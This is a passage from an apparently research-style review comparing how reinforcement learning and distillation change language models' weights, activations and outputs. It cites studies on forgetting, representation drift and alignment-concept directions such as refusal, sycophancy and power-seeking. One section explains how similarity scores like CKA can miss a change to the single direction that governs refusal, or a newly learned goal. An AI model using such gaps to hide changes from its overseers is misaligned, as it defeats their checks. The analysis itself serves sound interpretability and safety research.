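### Whether RL avoids principal weights

Measuring curvature directly takes too much computation in a large model that writes long answers, so Zhu and colleagues use principal weights as a proxy. They find these weights by approximating a matrix with its top k directions and selecting the positions with the largest entries in the approximation. They cite earlier experiments in which disturbing these weights sharply reduced reasoning performance.

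RL changed fewer of the principal weights than chance would predict, and more of the smallest weights. In the DeepScaleR model, Yu and colleagues found that 5.3% of the changed weights were among the top 10% of principal weights and 29.7% were among the smallest 10%.

Rounding could again explain much of this, since principal weights tend to be large and larger weights have a higher rounding threshold. Zhu and colleagues found that the remaining overlap with principal weights came mostly from weights that were also small, and fell further when they excluded those weights. But this leaves only larger weights, so the result fits either explanation.

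The comparison with SFT is weaker evidence than it looks, because SFT changed about 93% of the weights in Shen and colleagues' experiment. An update that changes nearly every weight overlaps with any group of weights at close to the chance rate, so the overlap reveals little about whether SFT favors that group. Zhu and colleagues' claim that SFT "targets" principal weights rests more on earlier work in which SFT did well when restricted to training those weights.

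Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GCPO*, measured the share of each update's energy (its squared size) that falls in the principal subspaces, which doesn't depend on counting positions. They did this at each step of GRPO runs from two instruction-tuned models. In Qwen3-8B, on average 93.8% of the energy fell outside the principal subspaces for both inputs and outputs. Interpreting this figure requires knowing how many directions count as principal. In a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, a random update would have 99.6% of its energy outside if 8 directions counted as principal, and 93.8% if 128 did. Yang and colleagues therefore also compute a corrected overlap by subtracting the share expected by chance. It jumped occasionally, and in the runs they show, repeated jumps came before a fall in accuracy.

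They then tested the effect of principal directions by editing the update at the 150th step of a Qwen3-8B run on tool use. They increased the part that fell in the principal subspaces while keeping the total size of the update to each layer the same. The more they increased that part, the further accuracy fell, and removing it raised accuracy above the original 56.9%. The same intervention with random directions did much less harm. This experiment supports the claim that changes along principal directions are risky better than the position counts do, although it measures accuracy, not curvature.

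### Rotating a layer without changing what it computes

Zhu and colleagues also tried to show directly that the starting weights determine where the changes fall. In an attention head, the value matrix produces a vector and the output matrix maps it back to the residual stream. The researchers rotated these vectors and built the reverse rotation into the output matrix. The two rotations cancel, so the layer computes the same function with different weights.

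They did this to layers 20 and 25 of Qwen3-4B-Base, and in layer 20 they also shuffled the order of the heads. After RL, they compared the changed positions with those from a run on the original model. The overlap dropped to chance in the two altered layers and stayed high in the others. The data and algorithm were the same in both runs, so they alone can't explain the shared positions.

The experiment shows that the positions of the changes depend on the particular numbers in the starting model, but it doesn't show which property of those numbers matters. Zhu and colleagues call it strong causal evidence that the model's geometry is the source of the bias, but the overlap would fall even if curvature played no part. Rotating a matrix in this way preserves its singular values and spreads the same function over different entries, so an update with exactly the same effect on the layer would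 land in different positions. The rotation also changes which entries are small, so the rounding explanation predicts the same result.

### Training only selected weights

If RL needs the weights outside the principal set, freezing the principal ones should do little harm. Zhu and colleagues selected groups of weights in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B before any training, let RL change only those, and averaged the scores on four maths tests:

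| Weights that RL could change | Share of weights | Score after 320 steps | Score after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4% | 56.9% |
| Small | 59% | 56.7% | 57.8% |
| Non-principal or small | 74% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Random | 74% | 55.3% | 56.9% |

Training only principal weights gave the lowest average at both points, and after 500 steps it was behind full training on all four tests. The model's outputs also moved away from the starting model's more slowly. The non-principal group was the same size and did better, which supports the theory.

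The case for training only the favoured group, weights that are non-principal or small, is weaker. After 500 steps, the model trained this way scored 1.5 points higher than one trained on a random group of weights of equal size. Nearly all of that difference came from the 2024 AIME, which has 30 questions. On the other three tests, the two models were within half a point of each other. Training only the small weights worked about as well and involved fewer weights. RL seems to work reasonably well in many parts of the model, and worst when confined to the principal weights.

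Yang and colleagues found a larger effect when they confined whole updates to certain directions. GLM4-9B scored 66.5% on 500 maths problems before RL. Its score rose to 74.6% when they kept updates out of the principal subspaces and fell to 62.6% when they kept updates inside them. Confining updates explains part of this gap, because updates confined to random directions left the score at 66.5%.

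### The same signature in agents

Most of this evidence comes from maths and code, where a program can check the answer. Zhu and colleagues extended their measurements to six models trained with RL to act over several steps. Three started from Qwen3-8B and learned web research, deep search and software engineering. The other three started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and learned planning, online shopping and household tasks in a text-based simulation. In all six, the principal subspaces rotated only slightly, the singular values stayed close to the original, and the weight changes again fell mostly outside the bands of principal weights. The published maps of these changes show only one layer from each of two models.

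The same signature also appeared in two versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with DPO and SimPO. Both methods use fixed pairs of answers, whereas the KL anchor argument relies on answers sampled during training. Either that argument applies beyond on-policy RL, or small updates leave this signature regardless of the training method.

### How few directions carry the update

RL updates have nearly full rank, but a few directions may still dominate them. Stable rank measures this by dividing the sum of the squared singular values by the largest squared singular value. The example matrix W has rank 2 but a stable rank of (9 + 1)/9, or about 1.1, because one direction dominates.

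Measured by stable rank, RL updates are more concentrated than SFT updates. In the DeepScaleR comparison, the stable rank is 16 for RL and 46 for SFT. Shen and colleagues found that stable rank grew during SFT and shrank during RL. The DeepScaleR update is still not low-rank, since its top 16 directions hold only about 20% of its energy, compared with 15% for the SFT update.

A small part of an update may account for most of its effect. Yu and colleagues kept only the top 1% of directions in each matrix's update and scaled them up to the full update's original size. With on-policy distillation, the model with the reduced update scored 41.5% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 39.4% for the full update and 29.2% before training. With SFT on the same teacher's text, the same reduction lowered the score from 38.3% to 1.7%. The SFT test was harsher, however, because the SFT update was about 17 times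 as large and its top directions, which held less of the energy, were magnified more by the scaling.

Shen and colleagues avoided this problem by restricting the training itself. They took 16 directions from the update about a fifth of the way through a run and confined the rest of the training to those directions. On-policy distillation was almost unaffected, while SFT got worse. Neither group tested its restriction on a model trained with RL, so the evidence for RL is less direct. Zhu and colleagues cite a report from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which rank-1 adapters matched full RL training. Yu and colleagues cite work by Cai and colleagues (2025) in which a few dominant directions of an RL update predicted later gains in reasoning.

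Zhu and colleagues compared ordinary LoRA with PiSSA, a variant that starts the adapter in the principal directions of the original weight matrix, in RL runs on two small models. PiSSA brought no clear gain, and its runs often collapsed sooner at high learning rates. So RL may need only a few directions, but they aren't the principal ones.

### What a shared location implies

RL on maths, RL on code and on-policy distillation changed many of the same weights in the same starting model. This overlap suggests that the different things a model learns don't each have their own place in the weights, which would make it harder to search the weights for a goal.

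The changes can fall in the same places even when one run succeeds and another largely fails. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) put seven base models of 3 to 24 billion parameters through mid-training, an extra phase of about 27 billion tokens rich in maths, code and science. They also applied RL directly to base models. They report that RL changed about 5% of the weights, in the same places with or without mid-training. RL greatly improved reasoning after mid-training, but most of the models given RL without it still scored near zero on the AIME.

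A map of changed positions is therefore a poor guide to what a model learned. Two runs can change the same weight in opposite directions or by different amounts, and the effect of a change also depends on the inputs that weight receives. If RL did give a model a goal, the changes that produced it could lie in the same stripes as those that made its answers longer or tidier.

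## How far the activations move from the base model

The effect of a weight change depends on the inputs that reach the weight, so researchers also compare activations. They run the base model and the trained model on the same texts, record the residual-stream vectors at a chosen layer, and measure how much the two sets of vectors differ, which is called representation drift.

Running n texts through the base model gives a table X with one row per text and d columns, one for each number in an activation vector. The trained model gives a table Y of the same shape. Each token in a text has its own vector, so researchers have to reduce these to one vector per text, usually by averaging them or taking the last one. Averaging over 200 tokens shrinks a change in a single token's vector to 1/200 of its size.

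### Ways to compare two sets of activations

The simplest measure is the distance between matching rows of X and Y. But this distance also grows if every vector merely becomes 10% longer, which doesn't change the relations between texts.

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares those relations instead. For each model, it subtracts the average vector from all the vectors, then takes the dot product of the vectors for every pair of texts i and j. The dot product is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. If sᵢⱼ is the result in the base model and tᵢⱼ the result in the trained model, then

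CKA = Σ sᵢⱼtᵢⱼ / √(Σ sᵢⱼ² × Σ tᵢⱼ²)

with sums over all pairs. The same quantity in terms of the centred tables is ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖). A CKA of 1 means that both models arrange the texts in the same way, and a CKA near 0 means that the arrangements are unrelated.

CKNNA, a variant of CKA, uses the same formula but sums only over pairs of texts that are among each other's k nearest neighbours in both models. It mainly compares local structure, so a CKNNA of 0.94 and a CKA of 0.94 don't indicate the same amount of drift.

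*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* uses a third measure, the PCA shift. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The PCA shift keeps only the position of each vector along these directions and measures how far the average position has moved:

PCA shift = ‖average position in the trained model − average position in the base model‖

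Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, apply the principal angle and the normalised spectral shift to activations, in the same way that other researchers apply them to weights. (RLVR is RL with verifiable rewards, such as a check of the final answer.) Each measure misses some kinds of change:

| Measure | What it compares | Changes it misses |
|---|---|---|
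| CKA | Similarities between all pairs of texts | Rotating or rescaling all the vectors together, or adding the same vector to every text |
| CKNNA | Similarities between close neighbours | The same changes, and movement among distant texts |
| PCA shift | Average position along the main directions | Movement outside those directions, or movement that cancels out on average |
| Principal angle | The main directions themselves | Changes in the amount of variation along them, and anything outside them |

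### RL and SFT at similar accuracy

A model may score lower on an old benchmark only because it has picked up a different answer format, so Shenfeld and colleagues measured drift in the activations. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct with RL and with SFT, chose models that reached similar accuracy on the new task, and ran them on random, unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs. CKNNA similarity to the starting model was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT.

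The learning rate is a less likely explanation here than in comparisons of public checkpoints. Shenfeld and colleagues tried rates from 0.00001 to 0.00005 for RL and from 0.00001 to 0.00009 for SFT, so the two ranges largely overlap. But they don't give the rates of the two models behind these scores.

It is also unclear whether the score of 0.56 measures distillation from a reasoning model, because Shenfeld and colleagues don't name the task on which they trained the two models in this comparison. The SFT model imitated one correct DeepSeek-R1 trace per question for maths, but for science it imitated answers from GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model.

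The Qwen3-14B pair in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* is closer to a test of distillation, because its SFT model imitated maths traces written by a larger Qwen model. Its RL model was rewarded for correct answers. The PCA shift was again smaller after RL than after SFT.

### Mid-training and RL

Runwal and colleagues found even less drift during RL. They put three 8-billion-parameter models, Granite-3.3, LLaMA-3.1 and Nemotron-H, through mid-training and then RL. They compared the checkpoints on 200 texts each from Wikipedia, web pages and a set of maths questions. The lowest CKA at any layer between the mid-trained model and the RL model was 0.9993.

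Mid-training had moved the activations much farther. On the maths questions, CKA between the raw base model and the mid-trained one was about 0.63 at the last layer of Granite-3.3 and about 0.41 at layer 48 of Nemotron-H. Granite-3.3's activations moved less on Wikipedia text, where CKA at the last layer was about 0.89.

Mid-training uses the same next-token loss as SFT, on a mixture of web text, chat and worked reasoning, so these results fit the idea that imitation moves activations more than reward does. But mid-training also changed the weights far more than RL did. In Granite-3.3, mid-training changed them by 17.5% of their overall size and RL by 0.03%. Runwal and colleagues had no SFT run that changed the weights as little as RL did, so their results don't show that RL moves activations less than imitation does for the same amount of weight change.

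CKA also tends to be too high when there are few texts relative to the number of entries in each vector, and here there were 200 texts and about 4,000 entries. With those numbers, even two sets of unrelated random vectors with independent entries would score about 0.95. This can't be the main reason for the scores near 1, because the same method gave 0.41 for mid-training, but it makes small departures from 1 harder to interpret.

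The activations drifted very little during RL, but performance improved a lot. LLaMA-3.1 solved 43.1% of a set of held-out maths problems before RL and 64.6% after it, while its CKA never fell below 0.9996. Whatever produced the gain accounted for very little of the activations that Runwal and colleagues measured.

### How close RL comes to a linear change

A language model's outputs depend on its weights in a complicated way, but a straight line approximates any smooth function well over a short enough distance. For example, near w = 3, w² is approximately 9 plus 6 times the change in w. If w rises by 0.01, the line gives 9.06 and the true value is 9.0601. If w rises by 1, the line gives 15 and the true value is 16.

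Nguyen and colleagues used this idea to test how far training takes a model from its starting point. They worked out how sensitive the starting model's outputs were to small changes in its weights, and used this to predict the effect of the changes that training actually made. They then computed the KL divergence between the trained model and this linearised prediction:

| Starting model | Training | KL divergence from the linear prediction |
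|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | 12.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RL on maths | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RL on code | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT on maths and code | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | RL on maths | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-4B | RL on maths | 0.05 |

A large value in the last column means that the linear prediction failed, not that the model is far from its starting model. The two 1.5B RL runs started from the distilled model, so their near-linear behaviour describes only what RL added to that model.

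Only the two runs from Qwen3-8B-Base provide a comparison of SFT and RL from the same starting point, and the SFT row of that pair probably contains a copying error. Nguyen and colleagues list 69.5% of the SFT model's weights as unchanged, but Zhu and colleagues reported 0.6% for that model and 69.5% for an RL run that started from it.

The size of the weight change also matters here, because a linear prediction gets worse as the weights move farther, and SFT moved them farther in these models. Nguyen and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that SFT can be close to linear. The result therefore describes these runs better than it describes imitation in general.

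Their activation measurements agree with the linear test. The principal directions of the activations turned less after RL than after SFT in every model they compared. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, they also compared gradients on 256 examples. The dot product of two examples' gradients indicates how much a small training step on one example would affect the model's output on the other. RL barely changed these dot products, while SFT changed many a lot.

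Theorists call this pattern the lazy regime, in which a model fits new data mainly by changing how much it relies on existing features and forms few new ones. A short RL run that stays in this regime is unlikely to create a new representation of an outcome. But it could increase the influence of one the starting model already had, which might be enough to produce a goal.

The linear approximation began to break down when Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct only on hard maths problems and extended the run from 512 to 2,048 steps. The model got worse at easy problems but solved more of the problems on which the starting model had scored zero. They ran each configuration only once, so it is uncertain when the approximation fails. Still, near-linear behaviour in short runs is weak evidence about models that developers train with RL for much longer.

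### Directions for alignment concepts

Global measures combine everything a model represents. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (Elcock, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead tracks seven concepts, including refusal, sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the evidence), power-seeking and corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown).

For each concept, they assembled examples with opposite behaviours, such as sycophantic and non-sycophantic continuations, and recorded the activation at the last token of each example. They chose the layer where the two groups were easiest to separate. The line between the groups' average activations, μ₊ and μ₋, gives the direction for the concept, and its length gives the separation. They measured how training changed the separation with

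separation ratio = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ after training / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ before training

A ratio below 1 means that the two groups have moved closer together.

Elcock and colleagues used SFT and RL to train four instruction-tuned models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on maths and on programming. For some concepts, such as refusal and power-seeking, SFT moved the groups of activations closer together and shifted the concept directions. Other concepts, such as stereotypes, stayed fairly stable under SFT. RL largely preserved the separation between groups. SFT used the reference solutions that came with the datasets, so it was not distillation from a reasoning model.

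SFT with a KL penalty gave results between those of ordinary SFT and RL. In Qwen2.5-3B trained on maths, the separation ratio for refusal was 0.87 with a weak penalty and 0.92 with stronger ones. Behaviour followed a similar pattern. Across alignment tests of two models, the average change was 4.7 percentage points with ordinary SFT and 2.3 points with the strongest penalty.

This comparison favours RL. The RL runs had their own KL penalty, used a quarter to a half of SFT's learning rate, and took fewer than half as many optimiser steps. Elcock and colleagues showed that RL with these settings preserved these concepts better than ordinary SFT, but they did not isolate the effect of the reward. They also ran each combination of model, method and dataset only once.

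Changes in separation correlated with changes in behaviour across checkpoints, with absolute correlations ranging from 0.57 for coordination with other AI systems to 0.95 for power-seeking. Such correlations can arise simply because some checkpoints drifted more than others in every respect. The sign of the correlation differed between concepts, so a smaller separation doesn't always mean worse behaviour. During SFT, some behaviours partly recovered while the activations kept moving away from the starting point.

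The separation ratio does not measure changes in a concept's direction. Suppose the difference between the averages is (3, 4) before training and (5, 0) after. Both vectors have length 5, so the ratio is 1, but the direction has turned by 53 degrees. The separation along the original direction has dropped from 5 to 3, so any part of the model that still reads that direction would receive a weaker signal.

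Imitation may also cause less drift when the model imitates its own text. In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models to recover from errors planted in their working. The training rewarded correct answers and also had each model imitate short repairs. They report that representations drifted less when the model imitated its own repairs than when it imitated a teacher's. They attribute this to the model already assigning higher probability to its own repairs.

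### Which attention heads do the work

Activations can also show which parts of a model are used for a task. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits, which are sets of components that together produce a behaviour. They searched only the attention heads in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, before and after training on science questions.

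They built pairs of questions that differed in one respect, such as the molecule or the labelling of the answers. While the model processed one question, they replaced the outputs of some heads with those from the other question. They then searched automatically for a small set of heads for which this replacement was enough to change the model's answer to the intended one.

The search found a circuit of 297 of the 576 heads in the starting model, about 265 in the SFT model and about 296 in the RL model. The SFT circuit contained 52% of the heads in the original circuit, and the RL circuit contained 68%. Because the circuits are so large, a random set of 265 heads would contain about 46% of the original circuit, and a random set of 296 about 51%. The overlap is therefore only slightly above chance after SFT but well above chance after RL.

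Rojas Nunez and colleagues started the RL run from the SFT model, which had learned from completions to the science questions. Their result therefore can't show what RL would do to the original model. It also doesn't show that RL preserved the original circuit, because SFT had already displaced almost half of it. If the measurements are accurate, RL brought some of the displaced heads back into use.

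That would be an interesting result, but noise in the search could explain part of it. Rojas Nunez and colleagues searched each model separately. If two searches on the same model agreed on only 70% of the heads, an overlap of 68% would mean almost nothing had changed, and the difference between 52% and 68% would be harder to interpret. The study also covers only one model and only its attention heads.

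On tests of older abilities, the RL model's outputs had a larger KL divergence from the starting model's than the SFT model's outputs did, even though the RL model's circuit was closer to the original. A smaller change in the circuit therefore doesn't guarantee a smaller change in outputs.

### What a score near 1 can hide

A high similarity score doesn't rule out an important change, because a single direction can control a behaviour. Earlier work found that one direction mediates refusal in language models, and Elcock and colleagues used the method from that work to extract their refusal direction.

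Suppose a model's activations vary independently and equally along 1,000 directions, and training replaces the information in one of them with something unrelated. Each direction here contributes to CKA in proportion to the square of its variance, so CKA is 999/1,000, or 0.999. Runwal and colleagues cite scores above 0.998 as evidence that RL preserved the geometry of the activations, and this model's score is also above 0.998. If the replaced direction had a tenth of the variance of the others, CKA would be 0.99999. But replacing it could still severely affect the model's behaviour if that direction determined whether the model refused dangerous requests.

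Some changes don't lower CKA. If training reversed the sign of the activations' component along one direction for every text, all the dot products between texts would stay the same and CKA would be 1. Adding a fixed vector to every activation would also leave CKA at 1, although researchers can steer a model's behaviour this way.

CKA can miss even larger changes when a few directions have high variance. If one direction has 100 times the variance of each of the other 999, training could replace the information in all 999 and CKA would still be about 0.91.

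Shenfeld and colleagues' scores of 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT still clearly show that SFT rearranged the activations more than RL did. But a high score after RL is only weak evidence that the model didn't learn a goal, because a goal might need only one direction. A low score after SFT isn't evidence that the model learned one, since a new writing style could affect many directions.

The total amount of drift also predicts its consequences poorly. In the image-classification experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, the size of the change in activations explained 52% to 55% of the variation in how much networks forgot, depending on the distance measure, far less than KL divergence did. The relationship between drift and forgetting differed by training method, so networks that drifted by the same amount could forget different amounts.

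The choice of text also limits these measurements. Shenfeld and colleagues used Wikipedia paragraphs, Runwal and colleagues used paragraphs and maths questions, and Elcock and colleagues used the last token before the model would begin its answer. A reasoning model does most of its reasoning after that point, as it chooses the next step or decides whether to check the last one. If RL taught a model to guide its reasoning towards a correct answer, its activations might differ from the base model's mainly there. Researchers could test this by running both models on the same reasoning traces and comparing their activations at the tokens where these choices occur.

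## Whether the reward or the training data causes the difference

RL models tend to stay closer to their base models than distilled models do, in weights, activations and outputs. It would be easy to conclude that reward changes a model less than imitation does. But a developer who switches from distillation to RL usually changes several other things as well:

| | Typical RL run | Typical distillation run |
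|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | The model in training, with fresh answers throughout | A teacher, before training begins |
| Wrong answers | Training makes them less probable | The developer removes them |
| Learning rate | Low | Often ten or more times higher |
| Amount of text | Many answers per question, with one score for each | One or a few traces per question, with a target at every token |
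| Starting point | Often a model that has already been through SFT | Often a raw or instruction-tuned model |

Some RL runs also have a KL penalty. Several groups have varied these factors separately, but they mostly measured forgetting, the loss of ability on tasks outside the new training.

### The model's own text and its wrong answers

Shenfeld and colleagues compared GRPO, 1–0 Reinforce, SFT and SimPO by using each to train Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on chemistry questions. GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce trained on the model's own answers, but only GRPO also made wrong answers less likely. SFT trained the model to imitate correct answers from GPT-4o. SimPO used the same correct answers and also made wrong answers from another model less likely. They measured forgetting as the drop in scores on six unrelated tests, including general knowledge, common sense and programming.

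1–0 Reinforce showed about the same trade-off between learning and forgetting as GRPO, and SimPO resembled SFT. At the same score on the chemistry questions, GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce, which trained on the model's own text, had moved less in KL divergence and kept more of the old abilities. Lowering the probability of wrong answers made little difference. SimPO and SFT use different losses, so comparing them doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of wrong answers, but 1–0 Reinforce differs from SFT almost only in the source of its correct answers.

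However, all four methods select for correctness, GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce through the reward and the other two through the choice of examples. On-policy training could not work without some selection. If training raised the probability of every answer the model wrote, right or wrong, the updates would cancel out on average, because the probabilities must add up to 1. The reward therefore determines which direction the model moves, while the source of the text seems to have more influence on how far it moves to reach a given score.

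Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their SFT models imitated correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model. One task was an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. With Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, SFT raised the puzzle score by 10.4 points but lowered the average on other tasks by 29.2. REINFORCE, which here amounts to training on the model's own correct answers, raised the puzzle score by 11.9 points and GRPO raised it by 29.2, both without loss on the other tasks.

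The first two runs are useful to compare because their models learned about equally well. In other comparisons, models trained with REINFORCE often learned much less than those trained with GRPO, and a model that has learned little is likely to forget less. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made almost no difference, except when Chen and colleagues trained Llama models to follow instructions.

### The nearest model that earns the reward

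Shenfeld and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why training on its own text should keep a model near its starting point. According to the theorem, under certain assumptions, RL with a reward of 1 or 0 ends at the model closest to the starting model among all those that always earn the reward.

Suppose a question has four possible answers, and only A and B are correct. The starting model gives A 40%, B 10%, C 30% and D 20%. Many different models would always be correct:

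| Model | A | B | C | D | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 10% | 30% | 20% | 0 |
| Rescaled | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always A | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Always B | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 2.30 |

The proof splits RL into two alternating steps. In the first, the model samples answers and training discards the wrong ones. The answers that remain are 80% A and 20% B, because discarding C and D doesn't alter the ratio of A to B. Of all the distributions that are always correct, this one is nearest to the model. For any such distribution q,

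KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p rescaled to the correct answers) − log p(correct)

The last term is the same for every q, and here it adds 0.69. The other term is zero only if q is the rescaled distribution. In the second step, training moves the model towards q by raising the log-probability of the answers that remain. Repeating the two steps leads to the nearest always-correct model that the network can represent. SFT doesn't tend towards that model. If the teacher always writes B, SFT takes the model to "always B", which is just as correct but more than three times as far away.

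The theorem needs strong assumptions. The number of answers must be finite. The possible models must form an exponential family, in which log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalising term, and at least one of them must always be correct. Each second step must fit q as well as the family allows, or miss by errors that add up to a finite total. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't generally form an exponential family. The proof also requires every model in the family to give every answer some probability. Such a model can't always be correct, so two of the assumptions conflict if taken literally, and the theorem at best describes a limit.

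The assumption about the second step matters even in the small example, because real RL takes many small gradient steps instead of fitting q each time. Suppose the model has one adjustable score per answer and follows the exact gradient. Each correct answer's score then rises at a rate proportional to that answer's probability, so A's lead over B grows. By the time 99% of the answers are correct, A has about 98% and B about 1%. Further training moves the model towards "always A", which has a divergence of 0.92, compared with the minimum of 0.69. This is still much closer than "always B". RL tends towards nearby models, as the theorem predicts, but it need not reach the nearest one.

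Chen and colleagues studied the same question in simulations that used one bell curve for old knowledge and another for the new task. When the model could form only one peak, SFT forgot slightly less than RL. When the model already had two peaks, RL moved the second onto the new task and left the peak for old knowledge largely intact, while SFT took probability away from it. RL also began to forget when the new task was farther from anything the model already did. RL's advantage may therefore depend on a starting model that can already produce something close to the desired answers.

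### SFT with better-chosen labels

If staying near the original model protects old abilities, SFT should preserve them as well as RL does when its examples are close to what the model already outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this in their image-classification experiment with a small three-layer network. They trained it on pictures of digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones. For a picture of an even digit, any even label counted as correct, so the network could solve the task in many ways. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

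In one SFT version, every even digit had the label 0 and every odd digit the label 1. In another, the labels came from an "oracle", a calculation of the correct distribution closest to the starting network's. That distribution keeps the network's preferences among the correct labels, like the 80% and 20% in the example above. SFT on the oracle's labels caused less forgetting than RL did. This is good evidence that, at least in this network, RL protects against forgetting only through the distribution it leads to.

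Two arbitrary ways of labelling the digits gave SFT different trade-offs, but both fell on the same curve of forgetting against KL divergence. The curve uses the divergence weighted by the starting model's probabilities, while the theorem is about minimising the divergence weighted by the trained model's. The choice hardly mattered in this network, since the theorem's version explained 93% of the variation in forgetting and the curve's version explained 96%.

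### Distilling a model trained with RL

The experiment closest to the comparison between RL and distillation used the same image network. Shenfeld and colleagues trained one network with RL, had it generate labels, and used SFT to train a student on those labels, repeating the student's training with a range of settings. The student matched its teacher's accuracy on both digits and clothing to within noise. They show this in a plot but don't give numbers for the difference or the noise.

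The student received no reward and never tried out an answer of its own, yet it kept as much of its old ability as the RL network did. Because imitating the outputs was enough, this result is strong evidence against the idea that RL retains more only because reward builds a different mechanism. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that forgetting depends on the distribution a model ends up with, not on how it got there.

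Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on language models. They saved the answers a model wrote during a GRPO run and used them for SFT. The resulting models gained marginally less on the new task than the GRPO-trained model and forgot only slightly more. This extends the finding beyond a network with ten possible outputs, although the results matched a little less closely.

Neither test gives much evidence about how close a typical distilled model will stay to its base. The RL teachers appear to have started from the same model as their students, so their text was already close to what the students would have written. DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, is far larger than the Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on its traces, and it has a different training history. Even a shared starting point doesn't guarantee a similar update to the weights. In Yu and colleagues' runs from one starting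 model, SFT on DeepScaleR's text changed the weights about 11 times as much as RL had.

Both tests also measured behaviour, not goals. The image experiment recorded accuracy on digits and clothing, which a student could match whether or not its internals resembled the teacher's. Similarly, a student language model could match its teacher's scores whether it had picked up the teacher's goal or only learned its habits.

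### A model's own answers can go stale

Sampling answers from the starting language model and keeping the correct ones draws text from the rescaled distribution, the one the oracle calculated for the image network. According to the theorem, SFT on such text should therefore preserve old abilities at least as well as RL.

Chen and colleagues tried this. They sampled five answers per question from the starting model, kept the correct ones and trained on them for two passes. The table gives the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points, for their two smallest models:

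| Starting model and new task | SFT on a larger model's answers | SFT on its own initial answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, following instructions | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic puzzle | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, following instructions | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic puzzle | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

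The prediction failed. SFT on the model's own initial answers caused far more forgetting than GRPO and, in half the cases, more than SFT on another model's answers. It also changed the model's outputs a lot. After training Llama 1B to follow instructions, the KL divergence from the initial model was 52.4 with this SFT and 2.6 with GRPO.

One likely reason is that five answers are a tiny sample of what a model might write. Training on them repeatedly teaches the model those particular texts, including their accidental wording, rather than the distribution they came from. In RL, the model keeps writing new answers, so accidental features mostly cancel out.

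Another experiment fits this explanation. Chen and colleagues had the model generate new answers at the start of each pass through the data and used them for SFT. The resulting model was at least as accurate as with ordinary SFT and forgot little or nothing. These runs lasted for more passes than the runs with severe forgetting, so the amount of training can't be the main cause. It seems important that the training text comes from a recent version of the model, but it need not be regenerated at every step.

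Cutting the learning rate to a tenth also reduced forgetting in SFT on the model's own initial answers, but the model then failed to reach the same score on the new task, even after ten passes. Chen and colleagues list one starting rate for each model and no separate rate for GRPO. If both methods used that rate, a difference in learning rate can't explain the gap between them.

Chen and colleagues' results also weaken the link between divergence and forgetting. In the language models that Shenfeld and colleagues trained, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting, less than in the image network. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 across their models, methods and tasks. The correlation is weak partly because it pools tasks on which the divergence ranged from less than 1 to more than 1,200. But even within a single task, a model can forget more at a lower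 divergence. On general knowledge, Qwen 1.5B forgot more after SFT on its own initial answers, where the divergence was 3.0, than after SFT on the larger model's answers, where it was 9.2.

### The same controls for weight changes

Mukherjee and colleagues asked whether the source of the training text also explains how many weights change. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SFT on the model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, more than most RL runs do. RAFT++, which collects new correct answers during training, left 69.4% unchanged.

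The paper also examines DPO. Developers often run SFT on similar text first, so that the preferred and rejected answers are no longer unusual for the model. The 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model was trained this way, and DPO left 81.4% of its weights unchanged. In two models that had not had this SFT first, DPO left only about 7% unchanged, as few as ordinary SFT does. So SFT can leave most weights unchanged and DPO can change nearly all of them, depending on how familiar the text is to the model.

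These comparisons are less tightly controlled than the experiments on forgetting. Some of the models are public checkpoints, and Mukherjee and colleagues don't match the learning rates. Miahi and Belilovsky consider the learning rate the main reason that so few stored weights change. How familiar the text is to the model doesn't fully explain the difference. The training text in RAFT++ stays closer to the current model's own output than the text in one-off SFT does, yet RAFT++ changed more than three times as many weights.

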